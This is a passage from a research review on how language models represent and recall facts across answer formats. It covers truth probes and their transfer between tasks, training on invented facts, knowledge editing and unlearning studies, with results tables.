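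They then edited the final activation, h. If u is the right token's unembedding vector scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h + (T − h·u)u

where T is the typical value of h·u when the model answers correctly. In most models, this put the right token first in the majority of failures. Since the researchers have to know the answer to make the edit, its success is not strong evidence that the model knew it. What happened next is more informative: most of the full answers were still wrong. If the model had retrieved a whole name and narrowly failed to start it, the first token should usually have released the rest.

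Supplying the first token of the correct answer in the prompt gives similar results. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this with 16 models and corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random token made accuracy worse. The correct token helped most when the model had already ranked it highly, correcting about two-thirds of the errors where it had ranked second to fifth, but fewer than a third where it had ranked below 1,000th.

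Part of the benefit comes from the information in the cue. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models the definitions of English words that each model had failed to produce in 21 attempts. Revealing the first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over another attempt without it, while a wrong letter lowered it. Xia and colleagues say their controls can't distinguish retrieving a stored word from searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. They also show that choosing a word from a list is weak evidence that a model had it available, because the models picked a plausible wrong word in 28–41% of cases when it replaced the right one.

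Ruscio and Thompson also compared prompts that asked the same question with a different layout or instruction line, where one version succeeded and the other failed. Inserting late activations from the successful version into the failing one raised the correct token's margin, and so did inserting only the outputs of the late MLPs. Late attention outputs had a less consistent effect. Both versions required the same answer, so the late activations may have carried the finished answer. The MLP result suggests that the late MLPs add support for the correct answer in the successful version that they don't add in the failing one. It remains unclear whether the model's processing of the two versions already differed when it looked up the fact.

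A model can also carry decodable information that never affects its answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives an example from counting, a task that requires no stored fact. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number of repeated tokens was easier to decode in a condition where the model gave the wrong number than in one where it answered correctly.

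### Truth probes from one task to another

Most research on transferring probes between tasks uses truth probes. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct example higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They tested the probes in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, each followed by a right or wrong option, and on the model's own short answers to trivia questions. The probes beat chance on both. On MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because the model doesn't know many of the answers, so the official labels often don't match what it represents as true.

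However, the probes were far from reliable. The trivia answers were correct 55.3% of the time. The best probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and roughly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Bao and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the model. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on their negated versions in Llama-2-7B for all six topics, but worked for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. So a smaller model may lack a consistent representation of truth even when the subject matter stays the same.

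Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on seven datasets to tell whether a model's own answers were correct, and most transferred badly to other datasets. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. When the team forced the probes to use as few dimensions as possible, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different dimensions.

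The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues found that probes did transfer between three sets of general factual questions, and the failures involved mathematics and biology. The studies also judged success differently. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, while Azizian and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the target task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 could therefore succeed by the first criterion and fail by the second.

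Neither study isolates the effect of answer format. Bao and colleagues changed the subject matter along with the format, so their positive result shows that some signal persists across both changes. Azizian and colleagues changed the subject and the kind of reasoning, but the model always wrote its answer freely, so their negative results can't show that lettered and open questions use different representations. In both studies, the probe read activations after an answer was already in the text, so it measured how the model represents that answer's correctness, not how the model recalled it.

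### What a failed transfer can hide

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have truth directions ranging from those that work in nearly all domains to those that work in only one. A probe trained in one domain may pick up a mixture of general and domain-specific directions and fail elsewhere, even though a more general direction exists.

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. They did badly on sycophantic answers, in which the model changed its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on everything.

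The low cosine similarities that Azizian and colleagues found can also be misleading. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, but the data varied along fewer than 100 effective ones. An ordinary cosine counts all the dimensions equally, including those that barely change and so can't affect a classification. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison of two probe directions, w₁ and w₂, by the covariance of the test data, Σ:

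similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Two probes can therefore be almost at right angles and still sort examples in nearly the same way.

A probe that succeeds after joint training on several domains is weaker evidence for a shared direction than a probe that is trained on one domain and works on others, as with Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth. If one direction marks truth in trivia and an unrelated one marks it in mathematics, their sum could work in both. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks, and took this as evidence that the directions were unrelated.

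A shared direction also need not be the one the model uses. Ying and colleagues found that shifting activations along domain-specific directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while shifting them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance.

Format may have contributed to the failures on sycophancy, since that dataset used lettered MMLU questions and the others used plain statements. But it can't be the whole explanation. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the sycophancy data in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, even though the format was the same for both.

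Some failures come from the way researchers label the training data. If correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, for instance, a probe can learn to detect length instead of truth. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers. Their probe had to predict whether the added word was appropriate, so neither the answer's length nor its style could reveal the label. After training only on trivia questions, nonlinear probes in three small models scored 0.68–0.74 on one new set of factual questions and 0.57–0.68 on another. They beat conventional probes in five of the six comparisons.

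Bhandari and colleagues also came close to testing a change of format with the questions and answers held constant. Adding "True" or "False" turns an answer into something like a verification question. They applied probes trained at the added word to the end of the same kind of answer without it. The probes worked in Gemma-2-2B but were near chance in Llama-3.2-3B, and none beat chance significantly in Qwen2.5-3B. The failures in Llama and Qwen might mean that these models represent correctness differently in the two forms. They could also occur if the models represented correctness the same way in both, because the probes had learned to detect a match between the added word and the answer, which can't exist before the word appears.

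### Keeping the fact and changing the form

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained truth probes in four models on medical exam questions written in textbook style, then changed one thing at a time. Other studies mix several of these changes together.

| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
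| The same facts rewritten for patients, as clinical notes or in slang | 0.10 |
| A different medical specialty | 0.03 |
| A different exam collection, the medical part of MMLU | 0.12 |
| A different exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Every prompt asked the model whether a given answer was correct, so the probes' performance fell between datasets even though the answer format and general subject stayed the same. To test whether the style of the questions caused the drop, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as the longer patient cases that the probes had seen in training, leaving the answers unchanged. They concluded that style was not responsible. When a study moves a probe from statements to a multiple-choice benchmark, the probe could therefore lose 0.1 or 0.2 in AUROC from the change of dataset alone.

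The probes also detected errors only about as well as a comparison of the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In a true/false format, the answer is itself a judgment of whether the statement is true, so a truth probe near the end of the prompt may just be detecting the answer the model is about to output.

A high score can even come from the wording of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

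share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A classifier that saw only fragments of the text reached 0.97–0.99 accuracy on two datasets of number comparisons that are widely used in research on truth probes. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model when a probe does equally well on them. Transfer to another topic is a stricter test. After training on those two datasets, the text classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, while probes on the model's activations reached 0.97. Taking the text classifier's score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probes covered 94% of the distance between them. By the same measure, the mythology probe, which averaged 0.79 against a floor of 0.60, covered just under half.

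None of these studies trained an answer probe in one format and tested it on the same kind of fact in another. The athletes in *Fact Finding* would suit such a test. One could train a probe to read the sport from sentence completions about some players, then test it on lettered questions about others. Shuffling the sports in each question would prevent the probe from succeeding by reading an option's position, and a classifier trained only on the players' names would provide a baseline. The most useful players would again be those whose sport the model gets right when completing a sentence but wrong when answering by letter.

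## Training and editing a fact in one format and testing it in another

Most of the experiments so far read or replaced the model's activations without changing its weights. Changing the weights tests more directly where a fact is stored. If the model uses one stored copy of the fact about Bobby Paterson for all answer formats, then teaching, altering or erasing that fact through one format should change the model's answers in all of them.

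When a change made in one format doesn't carry over to another, the cause is ambiguous. Suppose researchers train a model to complete the sentence about Love and Money with another bassist's name, and it still picks Bobby Paterson in multiple choice. The model may have a second copy of the fact that the training didn't change. Or it may have only one copy, which survived because the training changed later steps that only the completion uses. A newly taught fact has no older copy, so if the model can't give it in another format, it's more likely that the steps for retrieving it in that format were never trained.

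A change that carries over to the other format isn't conclusive evidence of shared knowledge either, because training adjusts a huge number of weights and could store the same fact in several places.

### Verification before generation

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training data contained only statements, ten for each fact. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues then tested them with open questions ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and with verification questions about right and wrong candidate answers, weighted so that always saying yes would score 50%. They examined the models' answers but not their internals.

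All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some stages, a model verified the facts with accuracy well above chance but generated almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but it never closed in the smallest Phi model.

When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the invented answers collapsed. Verification scores declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

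In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the statements with a new answer and trained the models again. The models then generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they judged both correct. The new training text did not include any statement that the old answer was wrong.

These results count against the idea that models verify a claim by recalling the answer and comparing it with the one in the claim. A model that worked this way couldn't verify facts it couldn't produce. The models were told to reason before answering, so they could have written the answer down first.

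The results don't show that the two formats use different stores, because verification may simply need a weaker signal. Let s(a) be how strongly the stored fact supports candidate a. Then the two formats might apply different rules to the same quantity:

generate a if s(a) > s(b) for every other candidate b

accept a if s(a) > θ, where θ is a fixed threshold

Early in training, s("Hoibalbali") could pass the threshold while other names still score higher, so the model would verify the cure but not generate it. During forgetting, the score could drop below those of other names well before it dropped below the threshold. After an update, the new answer could score higher than the old one while both stayed above the threshold. One store and one retrieval process can therefore produce all three findings.

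Generation is also harder because the model has to get every token of an invented name right. If a name has four tokens and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it produces the whole name 41% of the time. Verification may be easier still if the wrong candidate is a name that never appeared in training, since the model could accept any name that did.

The same results would also fit a model with a separate store for recognition. Comparing the two formats fact by fact could help distinguish the explanations. If one signal drives both formats, the facts a model verifies but can't generate should be those where the right answer is a close second when the model answers the open question. Separate stores would give no reason to expect this pattern.

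Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. They also used weekly music charts to look for the effect of updates. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

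The chart result is weaker evidence about updating, because each week's chart is a separate fact that stays true. Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers came from later weeks about as often as from earlier ones, which looks more like mixing up similar facts than failing to discard an old answer. GPT-5.4's wrong answers came more often from earlier weeks.

### Facts learned from biographies

Davidson and colleagues' statements were short and named the subject. Facts in longer texts can be much harder to retrieve with a question. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) wrote six-sentence biographies of 10,000 invented people, with the sentences in a fixed order. They also wrote questions about the same facts, but used the questions about only half the people for training. They then tested whether a model could answer questions about the other half,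 whose facts it had seen only in biographies.

They compared two schedules. In two-stage training, a model learned all the biographies and then the questions. In mixed training, it saw both kinds of text together. A shorter paper with the same title, which the team presented at a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026, gives these results for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Fact, in the order of the biography | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
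|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both models could complete about 97% of the facts in the biographies, so both had stored them. Both also answered nearly all the questions they were trained on. The two-stage model had therefore learned to answer questions, but it couldn't do so for most facts about new people.

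In the conference paper, the team looked for the cause by training linear probes to read the first token of a person's job from the model's late layers. In the two-stage model, the probes did much better when the prompt was the full biography up to the job than when it was a question. But when the team cut the biography to a short statement such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", the gap shrank to less than 10 percentage points. The main obstacle was the missing context, and the change from statement to question mattered much less.

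The design of the biographies suggests why. They allow 67,200 possible birth dates for 10,000 people, so about 86% have a birth date nobody else shares. A model can learn to predict someone's job from the date at the start of the biography and hardly use the name, but a question supplies only the name. In the longer paper, a classifier given just the name and the words introducing the job kept 81.6% of its full-biography accuracy after mixed training, but only 47.8% after two-stage training.

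A fact may thus fail to carry over because the model has one copy that it can reach only with a cue the other format doesn't provide, rather than because of a second copy or an untrained route. Jang and colleagues' experiment on the model's state during learning also suggested this.

The order of training may matter too. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, training on several forms of request before introducing the new facts helped a great deal, while practice with questions helped much less in two-stage training, where it came after the facts. The experiments differ in other ways, but both suggest that a model benefits from training on how facts will be requested before it learns the facts themselves.

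### What the shared weights show

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues also compared the activations produced by a biography and by the matching question. For jobs, the two were similar for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. They conclude that mixed training creates a representation that doesn't depend on format, and that recall fails without it.

This comparison adds less than it seems to. The percentages almost match the models' accuracy on jobs, 74.5% and 19.1%, but the team chose the directions along which they compared the activations partly to separate successful recall from failed recall, so the method itself produced some of the match. They also didn't test whether changing the activations would improve recall.

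They also tested the weights more directly. They identified the weights that biographies and questions had each changed strongly, and reset these to their values before training. They then searched the remaining weights for the set that best restored recall. Recall was lower than when the search could use all the weights, by 58.2 percentage points after mixed training and 27.6 points after two-stage training. About 470,000 shared weights were responsible for the difference after mixed training, and about 380,000 after two-stage training.

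Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that mixed training builds a larger shared foundation. But the mixed model had about twice as much accuracy to lose, with an overall score of 74.7% compared with 35.9% for the two-stage model. Relative to these scores, both models lost a little over three-quarters of their accuracy. The comparison is rough because the test of the weights used only 1,000 people, but it suggests that when the two-stage model recalls a fact, it relies on shared weights about as heavily as the mixed model does.

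### Practice in several formats

Training can also improve a model's performance in a format without teaching it the tested facts. Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on other items from the benchmarks in their four-format test, and tested only its answers.

| Training | Lettered | True/false | Fill-in-the-blank | Open | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
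| Lettered questions only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of items in all four formats, the rest lettered | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Every item in all four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Training on lettered questions helped the model answer lettered questions but had almost no effect on the other formats. The mixture in the third row used the same number of training examples and improved all four. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The share of items it solved in every format rose from 6.7% to 6.8% after training on lettered questions, and to 13.4% after full training in four formats.

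The test items were new, so the model probably didn't learn most of their answers during training. The gains must come largely from better use of what it already knew. Liu and colleagues describe this as more robust access to knowledge, but better output mapping could explain much of it.

Among items that GLM4-9B solved as fill-in-the-blank sentences, the share it solved in all four formats rose from 49% to 60% after full training, a relative increase of about 24%. True/false accuracy increased by almost the same amount, so the model may have become more consistent mainly because it got better at giving true/false judgements. This wouldn't explain the gains on open questions, which could come from better retrieval or from a better sense of what kind of answer the graders expected.

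The gains were also much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks. Full training raised accuracy from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions and from 62.1% to 62.3% on true/false ones. The model had apparently learned something about the original benchmarks as well as the formats.

### Edits that change the completion but not the verdict

In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, a new answer carried over easily to verification, but answers changed by targeted edits often fail to carry over. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods that descend from ROME and change selected MLP weights. One edit changed the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then asked the model to complete a sentence about her mother language, and separately to judge whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux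 is English" was true or false.

On one widely used set of facts, an editing method called MEMIT made Qwen2.5-7B complete 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer, but the model's true/false accuracy was only 37.3%. The other eight editing methods scored between 27% and 36% on the true/false test. On another set, MEMIT scored 96.5% on completions and 48.8% on true/false judgements.

Liu, Xu and colleagues use negated prompts to support their argument that the edits are shortcuts that link a name to a word. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts, but also to 69.4% of negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that handles "not" poorly in general might do the same, so the negated prompts are less informative than the true/false ones. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, which may have damaged it in other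 ways.

Differences in method explain much of the contrast with Davidson and colleagues' results. Editing methods search for a small change that makes "English" the next word after a prompt about Darrieux. That goal does not require the change to affect whether the model judges a statement to be "true". Davidson and colleagues trained all the weights on ten wordings of each fact. Their facts were also invented, so nothing learned in pretraining conflicted with them, whereas a model may have learned from many texts that Darrieux spoke French.

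Liu, Xu and colleagues looked only at the model's answers, so they can't tell whether, on the true/false question, the model used a second copy of the old fact or reached the original copy by a route the edit had missed. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined the internals of models after edits that appeared to work but left the old answer recoverable. It linked the old answer's return to particular attention heads and found a similar pattern after attempts to remove facts, with most of the heads in later layers. An old answer can therefore persist inside the model after an edit changes the output, though its presence in late heads doesn't show where in the model it came from.

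### Editing where the fact is looked up

If the old answer survives because an edit changes only the last steps of recall, editing an earlier step should work better across formats. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using the athletes from *Fact Finding* and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used probes to find the early layers where an athlete's sport rapidly becomes readable, and trained only the MLPs in those layers, the "fact lookup" components. For comparison, they trained components chosen by their effect on the output, as measured by causal tracing or a faster approximation, attribution patching.

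In one experiment, researchers trained the models to stop completing sentences about basketball players with "basketball". They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about which sport each player plays, with basketball, baseball, football and golf as options. A low score on these questions means the knowledge was successfully removed.

| Components trained | Still correct in completion | Still correct in multiple choice |
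|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

With attribution patching, the models never completed a sentence with the right sport but still chose it in multiple choice about three-quarters of the time. Training the lookup MLPs removed the answer from both formats, although the training used only completions. General performance on MMLU was about the same in all these cases.

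Here, localisation gave only a modest advantage over training the whole model. Its benefit was clearer when Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 individual athletes a new sport. Only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple choice. After those edits, the models gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than after the other edits. These findings complicate Hase and colleagues' conclusion that tracing doesn't help to choose where to edit, because causal tracing did badly again but choosing components by their role in recall worked.

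To examine the edits to individual athletes, Guo and colleagues also trained probes to read the sport of unedited athletes from the models' internals, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes still detected the old sport in early layers almost every time. After edits to the lookup MLPs, the probes detected the old sport much less often and the new sport earlier in the network.

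The probes help interpret the failed transfer here because they show that the old sport was still in the activations. Multiple choice could use it there even though the completion no longer did, so the failure need not mean that the model stores a second copy of the fact. The success of the lookup edits also suggests that both formats depend on the early MLPs, as one would expect if the model looks up an athlete's sport while processing the name.

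This evidence is strong for the first step of recall but doesn't show that there is only one copy of each fact. In one experiment with 16 facts, the lookup MLPs that Guo and colleagues selected contained over a billion weights, enough room for several copies. In Gemma-2-9B, training all the weights changed the probe results about as well as training only the lookup MLPs. The sports facts also suit this method unusually well, because a probe has to distinguish only three sports.

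*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes a reason why localisation helps remove knowledge even though it often fails to guide other kinds of training. It reports that the MLP parts of circuits move relatively little during further training, so the components researchers identify beforehand still matter afterwards.

### When a removed fact comes back

A model may still hold a fact even if it scores low on it after removal. Guessing among four options would give 25%, but Guo and colleagues' models chose basketball for only 11% of the basketball players, so they seem to have learned to avoid the right answer. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model that has lost a fact should give all the options almost equal probability.

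Guo and colleagues' relearning test offers some evidence that their edits to the lookup MLPs did more than teach the models to avoid the old answers. They retrained edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Since one athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, the recovered answers must have survived the edit in some form.

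A model trained to forget a claim using one set of questions can often still answer other questions about the same claim. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote questions about claims from scientific papers in four formats: multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason, in which the model judges a claim and a proposed reason for it. They divided the questions into two sets, trained models to forget one and tested them on both. With one method, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on computer science claims fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the set used for training, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other.

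Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress answers to particular questions and leave the underlying claim in place. They tested outputs but did not trace which components produced them. Their two sets don't separate the formats cleanly, so the result may come from a change of wording, a change of format, or both.

Forgetting did carry over in some cases. With another method, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on medical claims fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the set used for training and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the other set. But its MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been a loss of the ability to answer test questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) makes a similar point about multiple choice, where a wrong answer could mean that the model has lost the fact, ranks the options differently or can no longer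 write coherently.

The same problem arises when removed facts seem to come back. Researchers often retrain a model briefly after removing knowledge, and treat recovered multiple-choice accuracy as a sign that the knowledge was still there. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that such retraining restored the original accuracy when the researchers scored the option letters, but not when they scored the option text. The retraining may have repaired the model's ability to match options to their letters without bringing back the facts.
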